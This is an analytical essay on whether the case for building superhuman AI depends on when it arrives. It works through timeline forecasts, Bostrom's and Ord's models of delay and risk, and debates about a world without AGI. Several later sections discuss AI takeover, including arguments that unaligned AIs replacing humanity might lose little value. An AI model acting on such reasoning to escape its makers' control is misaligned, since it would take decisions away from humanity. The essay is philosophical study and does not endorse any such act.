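# Does the case for building superhuman AI depend on when it arrives?

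## What is being claimed when someone says superhuman AI should be built?

Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. People have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone should. Some of those most opposed to building it now also think that never building it would be terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to enforce a worldwide ban, because they expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Yet they write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds." A commenter on an online forum called that outcome "near-catastrophically bad" and grouped it with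 never defeating death, poverty or scarcity.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their sentence while arguing against hurrying, and they reject "now or never" as a false dichotomy. The forum commenter thought that longer waits would help, since they leave more chances to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Critics often take remarks like these to mean that the technology is close and humanity must therefore hurry, which misreads these speakers. The critics may still be right that some arguments for building superhuman AI depend on when it arrives, but identifying those arguments requires attention to how they are worded.

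### Superintelligence, AGI and timelines

Writers define superintelligence slightly differently. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the term for AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 concerns AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). The difference between "all" and "essentially all" might matter in a treaty, but it has little bearing on whether humanity should want superintelligence.

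Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first and perhaps lead to superintelligence. An AGI that could do AI research might help build a better AI, which would be better still at the research, and they think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Their draft treaty would therefore halt development before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research.

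A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Mowshowitz (2026) asks "Time Until What?" in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and the question has several answers. People may be forecasting when a system with some particular ability will exist, when AI will visibly change the physical world, when it will run AI research without human involvement, or when human decisions will no longer affect what follows. Those dates could be years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord lists fourteen common errors about timelines in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), including using the same words to forecast very different things.

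### Three claims that come apart

Someone who says that humanity should build superhuman AI may be making any of three claims. The *eventual claim* is that humanity should build it at some unspecified time. The *speed claim* is that building it sooner is better than building it later, for example in 2035 rather than 2085. The *date claim* is that somebody can or will build it by a particular time, such as 2030.

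All three claims appear in print. Soares, posting as So8res (2022), made the eventual claim in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, calling it "critically important for humanity to build superintelligences eventually". The speed claim appears in an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares report in order to reject it: superhuman AI could cure the diseases of ageing much faster than human researchers will, so more people die with every delay. Forecasters have made many date claims.

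A little notation helps to keep them apart. Let V(*t*) stand for how good the world's prospects are if humanity first builds superhuman AI *t* years from now, and V(never) for how good they are if it never does. Then:

- The eventual claim: V(*t*) is greater than V(never) for at least one *t*.
- The speed claim: V(*s*) is greater than V(*t*) where *s* is earlier than *t*. A sweeping version covers every pair of dates, while a modest one might cover only, say, 30 years against 300.
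- The date claim: the chance that somebody builds it (or could build it) within *t* years is at least some stated figure. There is no V in it at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V(never) is 0, V(5) is −100 and V(50) is +100. The eventual claim is then true, because building in 50 years is better than never building, but building in 5 years would be a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this view. They think superhuman AI offers real benefits, but that we would lose them by rushing to build it.

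The speed claim can also hold without the eventual claim, though this is less obvious. If V(never) stays at 0, V(5) is −10 and V(50) is −20, then sooner is better than later, but never is better than both. Someone might hold this view if they wished that nobody would ever build superhuman AI, but feared that during a long wait computing power would grow until dozens of rivals could build it at once. If it has to come, they would rather it came while few could build it.

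The date claim implies neither of the others, since a person can forecast superhuman AI and dread it. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). That is about as early a date as anyone accepts, and they conclude from it that the industry should pause or slow down, because no company is on track to align such a system.

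The eventual and speed claims don't imply a date either. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Someone who holds the speed claim can be just as unsure of the date, because they can believe that each year of waiting leads to more deaths without knowing how many years the wait will last.

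The claim that superhuman AI should be built eventually does assume that building it will be possible at some time. That assumption is much easier to defend than a predicted year of arrival, because scientists have been far better at judging whether a technology is feasible than when it will arrive. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, recounts that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. It also notes that people have been calling fusion power "twenty years away" for half a century.

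"Can or will" also combines two different claims about the date. Another error on Ord's list is treating a forecast of what could happen as a forecast of what will. Chips, money and ideas determine what engineers can build by 2030, but what they will build also depends on what companies and governments choose. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so citing it as proof that slowing down is futile would be a mistake.

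### Changing the date

We can test whether an argument depends on a timeline by supposing that superhuman AI first becomes possible in 5, 50, or 500 years, and checking whether each premise is still true in each case. If a premise fails at one of these dates, we then check whether the conclusion needs it. If the conclusion stands at all three dates, the argument is timeline-neutral.

The exact numbers don't matter much. Five years falls within the plans of a government or a company. A large share of the adults now alive will die within 50 years, and everyone now alive will die within 500, unless medicine changes a great deal. Such a wide spread has some basis, since Ord puts 80% of his probability on a range from about three years to more than a hundred.

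"We should cure malaria" is a similar claim that doesn't involve AI. Its premises are that malaria makes people ill and kills them, that a cure would end this, and that finding one would do less harm than the disease does. We can then vary the year in which a cure first becomes possible.

| | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria is still harming people | yes | probably | perhaps, if nothing else has ended it |
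| Children alive today benefit | most of them | the survivors, late in life | none |
| Clinics need bed nets in the meantime | for a few years | for decades | for centuries |
| We should cure malaria | stands | stands | stands, if malaria is still there |

If a malaria cure arrives later, different people benefit, and a health minister with a fixed budget would split it differently between nets and research. The conclusion that we should cure malaria still holds, and people who say so don't seem to be predicting that a cure will come soon. The case is weakest for very distant dates. Over 500 years, something else may have ended malaria already, such as the disappearance of the mosquitoes that carry the parasite, and a cure would no longer be needed. In general, the later the date, the harder it is to defend a premise that nothing else will fix the problem first.

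The claim that we should cure malaria soon also holds regardless of when a cure becomes possible, because having it a year sooner spares that year's patients. People rarely separate "we should do it" from "we should do it soon" when discussing malaria, which is harmless because no one thinks a hurried cure might wipe out humanity. The two claims need to be separated for superhuman AI, because the dispute is mostly about the danger of building it too early.

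The same test can be applied to Soares's 2022 argument that humanity should build superintelligences eventually. His premise is that whether the universe's vast resources go towards something wonderful depends on how much thinking goes into the task, and how good that thinking is. Neither the premise nor the conclusion depends on whether superhuman AI arrives in 5 years or 500. A sceptic could still doubt that the universe's resources are humanity's to use, or that superhuman AI would ever be safe enough to help use them, but forecasters' past mistakes are not an objection to the argument.

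The argument from ageing and disease holds up much worse if superhuman AI arrives later. If superhuman AI is possible in 5 years, it might save many people who are ill or old today. If it takes 50 years, most of them will have died, and if it takes 500, it can't help any of them. An advocate can reply that there will be sick people in 500 years too, but that is a different argument about different people, and whether it is as strong depends on an ethical question.

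The same test applies to demands for a ban. The late-2025 statement printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Neither condition specifies a year, so both are the same at 5, 50 or 500 years. They also leave open whether superhuman AI should eventually be built, since people who hope to see both conditions met within a decade and people who expect they never will be could all sign. Scher and colleagues describe a halt lasting as long as alignment takes, "potentially decades". Whether a halt on such terms would ever end is a further question.

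### Whose interests count

On a *person-affecting view* of morality, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, the interests of people whose existence depends on our choices also count. The two views therefore include different people in V. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts the person-affecting perspective and uses it to argue for a speed claim, that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes "reasonably soon".

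If a malaria cure arrives in 5 years, the choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views hardly matters, because most of the patients are already alive. It matters much more if the cure arrives in 500 years. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed had the decision gone the other way. On a strict person-affecting view, almost no one's interests count in favour of a cure that arrives in 500 years. Many people will find that conclusion odd, which gives them a reason to doubt the strict view. Anyone who accepts the conclusion should also accept that the eventual claim about AI is strong at 5 years (if the AI is safe), weaker at 50 and has almost no force at 500. On the impersonal view, people alive in 2526 count as much as anyone, so the date can change without weakening the claim.

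So the question of whether the case for superhuman AI depends on when it arrives has no single answer, even for a single argument with fixed wording. Two people may agree on every fact about the technology and still answer it differently.

### Why the claims run together now

Forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI have moved much earlier in a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. Their forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would choose automated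 researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI.

In November Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo among them, brought that milestone forward to 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was a report from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They extrapolated from the acceleration in several ways and got dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

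Others have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz thinks the superhuman researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Ord said in July, before the METR report, that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world or at least doubling the speed of science was 2038. MIRI offers only a best guess that the time left is "probably not long".

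With near-term forecasts for superhuman AI in the news, a listener who hears that humanity should build it will naturally think the speaker means next year. Ten years ago, the same sentence would have sounded like philosophy. Speakers add to the confusion when they present their forecasts and their hopes for the far future together, as people who have both often do.

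## If the long run is what counts, is there any reason to hurry?

Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and a typical species lasts about a million years. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, as Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, and humanity could last at least a thousand times longer than that if people moved to younger or longer-lived stars. On that scale, it could matter enormously whether superhuman AI arrives at all, but it hardly matters whether it arrives in 2030 or 2080.

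### Why "never" might be a disaster

The long-run argument for the eventual claim takes the impersonal view, so it counts people who will exist only if things go well. It has four premises:

1. The future could contain a vast number of lives worth living.
2. Most of those lives depend on technology far beyond today's.
3. Without superhuman AI, something would probably destroy humanity before it developed that technology.
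4. A superhuman AI that worked as intended would supply the technology and remove most of the danger.

If all four claims are true, V(never) is a tiny fraction of what V(*t*) could be if *t* is a date when the AI is safe to build, and none of the claims includes a specific year.

The best-known estimates of the size of the future come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one such computer at every star could run 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. Readers who doubt that a simulated human would really be a person can use his other estimate of 10 billion biological humans around each star, or 10²³ in all, which is still more than ten trillion times the present population.

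Nobody can settle another star with today's technology, so the second premise is safe. It is much less clear that settling one requires superhuman AI. *Astronomical Waste* is about advanced technology in general, and human scientists could still work on spacecraft, medicine or energy under a ban on superhuman AI. They might well succeed on their own given 10,000 years, but they might not have that long.

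Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe is *r* in each year. To get through *n* years, humanity has to get through every one of them, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Small yearly risks add up:

| Risk per year | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
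| 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The top row is an illustration. The other two come from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), which took them from estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice*. The bottom row covers natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and the middle row adds nuclear war and environmental damage. Neither includes dangers from technologies that are still immature, such as engineered viruses. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a world without AI would be in far more danger than any of these rows suggests.

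The figures in the table also depend on *r* staying constant for 10,000 years, which nobody should expect. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be only about 18%. So the argument works only if the danger persists for as long as humanity goes without superhuman AI and drops once the AI exists. Showing that the world is dangerous now isn't enough to establish either.

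The arrival date has little effect on this argument. If superhuman AI first becomes possible in 500 years, and *r* is 0.1% until then, there is a 39% chance that a catastrophe comes first. But if none does, people then will face the same choice between building it and never building it, with the same billions of years ahead of them.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or keep collapsing and recovering. Even a million years of pleasant life on a plateau would count, because Bostrom defines existential catastrophe by the potential that humanity loses. Calling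 stagnation an existential catastrophe is therefore no extra evidence that it is bad, and anyone who doubts that lost potential matters so much will doubt the definition too. Never building superhuman AI amounts to permanent stagnation only if human scientists can't reach maturity without it.

### What a delay costs

Bostrom also estimated that each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, the loss is still more than 10¹³ a second. Someone who considered only these figures would conclude that hardly anything matters as much as speed.

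He concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Such a delay would lose very little of the future compared with an existential catastrophe, which would lose nearly all of it. For a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

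That figure is easy to reconstruct. If the good future would last a billion years and humanity has some chance of reaching it, raising that chance by one percentage point adds 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years, to its expected length. A delay of 10 million years reduces the expected length by at most that much. Since galaxies last for several billion years, the true figure is higher.

With a billion years at stake, a 50-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 20 million, and a 500-year delay if it lowers it by one in 2 million. The speed claim still holds on this view, because if the risk were exactly the same at both dates, V(5) would exceed V(50) by 45 years of an enormously populous civilisation. But we shouldn't expect the two risks to be within one in 20 million of each other, so whichever date is safer is better.

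The paper's title has caused some confusion. According to an encyclopedia entry called *Astronomical waste*, people often use the phrase for what humanity would lose by going extinct, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from settling the stars late. He thought that loss mattered less than extinction.

The strength of the reason to hurry depends on whether a life in a million years counts as much as a life today. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would survive "some degree" of discounting future welfare, but the rate would have to be low. If each year's welfare counted for 1% less than the previous year's, the whole future would be worth only about 100 years at full weight. A one-percentage-point gain in safety would then justify a delay of about one year. Ord reports that moral philosophers generally reject this kind of discounting, and that people in experiments don't much care when a benefit to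 somebody else arrives. Still, someone who does discount at 1% has a real reason to hurry, whatever the forecasts are.

The ten-million-year figure also depends on the danger ending once superhuman AI exists. If civilisation went on facing a 0.1% risk of destruction every year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and one percentage point of safety would be worth about ten years of waiting. So the long-run argument against hurrying works only if superhuman AI is very dangerous when built too early and makes the world extremely safe when humanity gets it right. That combination is slightly odd, though plenty of people believe both parts.

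### When the end comes forward too

Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), found a further problem with hurrying, which is that whether faster progress of any kind is a gain depends on how human history ends. He imagines a burst of activity that leaves humanity's science, economy, institutions and morals permanently one year ahead of where they would have been. If life tends to get better, people in almost every later year will be better off, but that alone doesn't make the burst a gain overall.

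Suppose a year of human history is worth 1 now and will be worth 10 at the end. If the end date is fixed, perhaps because the sun burns out, then bringing all progress forward by a year skips a year worth 1 and adds another year worth 10, so humanity gains 9. But if humanity destroys itself, for example by discovering a weapon that soon leads to extinction, then the discovery, and so extinction, also comes a year sooner. History is the same except for the missing year, and humanity loses 1.

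In Ord's notation, *v*₀ is the value of humanity per year now, *v*τ is its value per year at the end, and δ*t* is the length of time by which progress moves forward. The change in total value is then approximately:

- (*v*τ − *v*₀) δ*t* if the end date is fixed
- −*v*₀ δ*t* if the end moves forward too

Someone unsure whether the end date is fixed might still favour speed. If the final years are worth ten times as much as present ones, a 10% chance that the date is fixed is enough to break even, since a 10% chance of gaining 9 balances a 90% chance of losing 1. Ord calls this a promising way to rescue the case for faster progress.

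But even then, the benefit would be modest. Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future, so bringing progress forward by a year is worth no more to a species with a billion years left than to one with a million, unless the longer-lived species also reaches a better state. A longer future does make survival more valuable, because a catastrophe loses all the years that would have followed. For a species with a million years ahead of it, Ord estimates that a one-year advance is about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near term. He thinks the improvement in survival looks much more achievable, so he reaches Bostrom's conclusion by a different argument.

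Superhuman AI doesn't fit the model neatly, because building it sooner moves one technology forward while institutions and alignment research may stay where they were. The effect could therefore be worse than a uniform advance. It could also be better, because some dangers come with the passing of time, and Ord allows that a civilisation that jumped ahead by a year might skip a year's worth of them. If so, the advance could be worth having even though it would also bring forward humanity's later, self-inflicted dangers.

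None of this affects the case for building superhuman AI eventually. Ord sets aside the argument that progress is better than stasis, and says this may be true even if progress eventually kills us.

### The dangers of waiting

If waiting is dangerous, someone who cares only about safety may have to hurry. McAleese examines this using a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State risks*, such as asteroid strikes or nuclear war, build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them. *Step risks* come with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence gives people more time to make that step safer, but state risks keep building up and other risky steps may come first.

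He starts by guessing that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He guesses that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. State risks are only 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of research would remove. If there were no other dangers, he concludes, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much harm.

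One possible reason to hurry is that an aligned superintelligence could help humanity through the dangers of other technologies if it were built before they arrived. Ord's book gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen technologies another 1 in 30, and a set of other human-made risks 1 in 50. McAleese combines these into a risk of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. But hurrying leaves less time to work on alignment. McAleese would rather slow down all the risky technologies together and speed up the protective ones, although he admits this would take a great deal of coordination.

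For any given year, his test is whether waiting would reduce the risk from AI by more than it increases the risk from everything else. We can put his guesses into the cumulative-risk formula to calculate the total risk for different arrival dates. Each total combines the risk from the AI itself with the risk of a catastrophe before it arrives. The last column uses 0.1% a year because an 8% risk spread evenly over a century is a little under that.

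| Wait before building it | Risk from the AI | Total with 0.003% baseline risk | Total with 0.1% baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 50 years | about 0 | 0.15% | 5% |
| 500 years | about 0 | 1.5% | 39% |
| Still not built after 10,000 years | none | 26% | 99.995% |

With either baseline, 50 years is much better than 5, and 500 is worse than 50. So the speed claim can be false over the first few decades but true over the following centuries. Speed can become urgent if the baseline risk is near the higher figure and alignment is already solved. McAleese likewise accepts a delay of some years but thinks one of hundreds or thousands would probably be unwise, because alignment research would bring diminishing returns while other dangerous technologies kept appearing.

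The turning point falls at 50 years because McAleese guessed that alignment would take 50 years, and he calls his estimates very uncertain, so the exact figure means little. Step risks don't arrive evenly, and one bad decade for biotechnology could contain most of a century's danger. Extra years also help only if somebody uses them well. McAleese shares the fear that cheaper hardware would let many rivals build a superintelligence, and adds that the smaller ones might have no safety team, so the risk from AI might rise during a delay. Still, someone who favours hurrying now would have to think that a year's delay reduces AI risk by less than it adds to other risks, which is about a tenth of a percentage point on the higher baseline.

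### Settling for a human future

Some people think a future without superhuman AI wouldn't be much of a loss. H.F.'s January 2024 forum post *Why can't we accept the human condition as it existed in 2010?* describes a world in which nobody ever develops AGI, humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, and each person ages and dies within about a century. H.F. asks why anyone concerned about extinction would refuse this, since the surest way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it.

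One commenter answered that such a world needn't be terrible, but that a world with the new technologies would be much better. Another quoted Bostrom's later estimates that the whole future could hold 10³⁵ human lives without digital people and 10⁵⁸ with them. If humanity stayed on Earth, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, there would be only about 10¹⁷ lives before the planet became uninhabitable.

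10¹⁷ lives is also about a million times as many people as have ever lived, and H.F. could fairly ask why that isn't enough. H.F. doesn't accept that digital people would be people, and thinks that quality of life matters, not the number of lives. A total utilitarian would consider 10¹⁷ lives negligible beside 10³⁵, but the gap may be small to someone who thinks that additional lives matter less and less as their number grows. The long-run case against "never" is weaker than it looks if it depends on multiplying the number of stars by the number of people each could support, because many thoughtful people reject that way of measuring what's at stake.

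But they will probably want the 10¹⁷ people to exist, so the baseline risk matters again. A commenter objected that civilisations have tended to collapse after a few hundred years and that this one isn't stable. H.F. replied that collapse isn't extinction and that humans have recovered from it before. H.F. would prefer certain collapse without AGI to a more than 5% chance of extinction with it. Another commenter asked how many nuclear wars humanity could survive if it had one every 200 years.

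H.F.'s bargain looks good over a century and worse over ten thousand years. Suppose that building superhuman AI carried a 5% risk of extinction but then ended every other danger. A world without it would be likelier to last 10,000 years only if its own risk stayed below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The risk from natural hazards is well below that threshold, at 1 in 10,000. The risk from nuclear war alone is above it on Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, though his figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. If the AI carried a 45% risk, as in the five-year row of the table above, H.F. would come out ahead at a baseline risk of 0.003% a year. That is a good reason to wait until the AI is less dangerous, but it is a reason never to build it only if the danger can't be reduced.

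H.F. might also say that a good future is enough, and that nobody has a duty to gamble for a better one. Arguing that the better future would include more stars or have a higher value doesn't answer this objection. Someone who holds it can accept that V(*t*) exceeds V(never) for some *t* and still deny that humanity *should* build superhuman AI, especially if the people who bear the risk didn't agree to it.

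Within days, H.F. added a note to the post saying that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic. That leaves open whether a world with permanently stalled technology would be desirable.

Others who want a future without AGI don't go so far. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* calls for building many other kinds of AI while staying away from uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, "at least for a while". The post *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* uses the same words to qualify its claim that things could go well without the technology. Both reject the idea that life without AGI is so bad that humanity must accept extra risk to escape it soon, but the qualification leaves open whether to build it eventually.

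### If the AIs would do just as well

Other critics accept all the large numbers but object that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid that killed every living thing on Earth, would leave AIs that could settle the stars. The AIs might fill the supercluster with conscious minds that lived well, and an impartial utilitarian would have to count those lives too. If so, a takeover would lose little of the long-run value, and Bostrom's argument would give no reason to accept a delay to prevent one. Some of these critics suspect that their opponents care about the human species as such. They point out that every generation of humans dies and gives way to another, and few people call that an existential catastrophe.

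In a comment titled *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, William MacAskill, author of *What We Owe the Future*, separates how long civilisation lasts from how good it is on average. He says that human civilisation's survival matters less if a non-human civilisation would use the same resources similarly well. A forum post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, goes further and calls alignment work "very plausibly neutral" for a total utilitarian. But it adds that alignment work could be clearly beneficial if it makes future minds more likely to be conscious, since a universe full of unconscious machines would contain no welfare. The post argues that supporters of alignment should prove this connection before relying on it.

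Those who argue against delay have a heavier burden of proof than this suggests. Suppose that a 50-year delay would lower the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, and that a billion years are at stake. On Bostrom's kind of arithmetic, the delay is still worthwhile if the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours by more than five parts in a million. So hurrying is justified only if the AIs' expected achievement matches ours almost exactly or exceeds it.

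Complete ignorance about which civilisation would be better doesn't make their expected values equal to within five parts in a million, though a defender of the objection might cite it as a reason to give neither a lower estimate. And if the AIs' expected value were even slightly higher, the same arithmetic would make a takeover desirable, which most people making this objection would presumably not want to conclude.

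There are also reasons to expect the AIs to do worse, at least by human standards. Children grow up with their parents' genes and much of their culture, so they usually care about many of the same things. An AI that had escaped its makers' control would by definition have goals they didn't intend. It would have learned from human writing, which might bring its goals closer to ours, but nobody has shown how close.

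Human beings may not set a high standard. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures. That makes it easier for AIs to equal us, but it also gives an impartial utilitarian something better to aim for than an accidental successor. A critic replying to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that if humans and unaligned AIs would both waste most of the available value, humanity should want to hand over to a successor that it had built carefully, with moral views that people could broadly accept. An essay in Forethought's newsletter likewise favours handing decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, on the grounds that they are more likely to get important moral questions right. Building an AI like that would probably take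 longer than building whichever one comes first, so a person with no loyalty to the human species could still favour waiting.

Some people do have that loyalty and see nothing wrong with it. A commenter on *Why I am not a successionist* would prefer our actual descendants to spread across the planets, even if they did so more slowly and with less total welfare than AIs would manage. The commenter likens this to humans evolving from apes, and an AI takeover to chimps raising llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. People with this view reject the impartial arithmetic that *Astronomical Waste* relies on, so they can't use its figure of ten million years. They don't need it, because they care about human descendants in particular, and a takeover would leave none, however well the AIs behaved.

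## Does the argument from people now alive need a date?

If superhuman AI could cure ageing and disease, a fifty-year delay would barely shorten a billion-year future, but most adults now alive would die waiting for the cure. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts from the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because old age and illness will kill us all within decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

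The paper takes the person-affecting view and measures how things go for people by the length and quality of their lives. That is a surprising choice for Bostrom, who wrote *Astronomical Waste* and hasn't withdrawn its argument. He planned to analyse timing from the impersonal view as well, but put that off to keep the paper from growing even longer, and admits that it "might never get done".

### Now or never

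His first model allows only two choices: launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he estimates that the average person has 40 more years to live, since people worldwide live to about 73 and their median age is a little over 30. He supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

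Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97.1%. A smaller benefit lowers the limit. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, because ageing proved incurable, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%. If AI also made each year of life twice as good, launching would be the better choice at any risk below 67%.

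At a 97% risk of death, life expectancy after a launch is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years expected without one. But those 42 years are an average of death today in 97 cases out of 100 and 1,400 years of life in the other three. Hardly anybody would choose that over an ordinary lifespan. Bostrom remarks that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When a commenter on the forum version of his paper objected to the 97%, Bostrom answered that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the model shows only that life expectancy goes up.

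The model also leaves out every launch date except today, comparing only V(0) with V(never). If V(0) is larger, the eventual claim is true for people now alive, but V(1) or V(10) might be larger still. A heart patient who prefers surgery today to no surgery at all should still wait a month if a much better surgeon is about to arrive.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before a launch, and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. Let *p* be the chance that launching at a given moment would kill everyone. Safety research reduces *p* at a continuous proportional rate *k*. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105.

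Now suppose that everyone is ready to launch, and somebody proposes waiting a little longer. For each person alive, the wait has one cost and two benefits, which we can write as rates per year:

- They may die before the launch. The chance is *m*₀, and they would lose an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years of life.
- The launch becomes safer. The chance of success rises by *kp*, and success is worth 1/*m*₁ years.
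- They live through the wait itself, which is worth one year per year.

The cost and the benefits balance when:

*m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ = *kp*/*m*₁ + 1

Multiplying through by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the launch threshold, the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

With 10% yearly progress, *p*\* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6%. At that level, another year of research would remove just under two percentage points of risk. But a person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 81% chance of success, so waiting lowers their chance of benefiting by just over two percentage points. The extra year of ordinary life makes up the small difference.

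If the risk starts at *p*₀, it takes (1/*k*) ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) years to fall to the threshold. These are the results for several rates of progress:

| Risk removed each year | Launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
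| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The waits match those Bostrom published, except that he printed 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A commenter who recalculated his results found the error.

The first row contains the same 97.1% as the now-or-never model, because if nobody can make AI any safer, there is no point in waiting. So anyone who cites 97% as the risk worth running is assuming that safety research achieves nothing. If it halves the risk every year, people should wait until the risk falls to 3.4%.

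The longest waits are in the middle of the table, where research progresses at a moderate pace. When research is very fast, the danger soon falls to the threshold, and when it is very slow, people die before they see much benefit from it. With moderate progress, the people in the model eventually launch at a risk of nearly one in five that everyone dies, which is lower than 97% but still far more than anybody would tolerate from a power station.

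### A lifespan in place of a date

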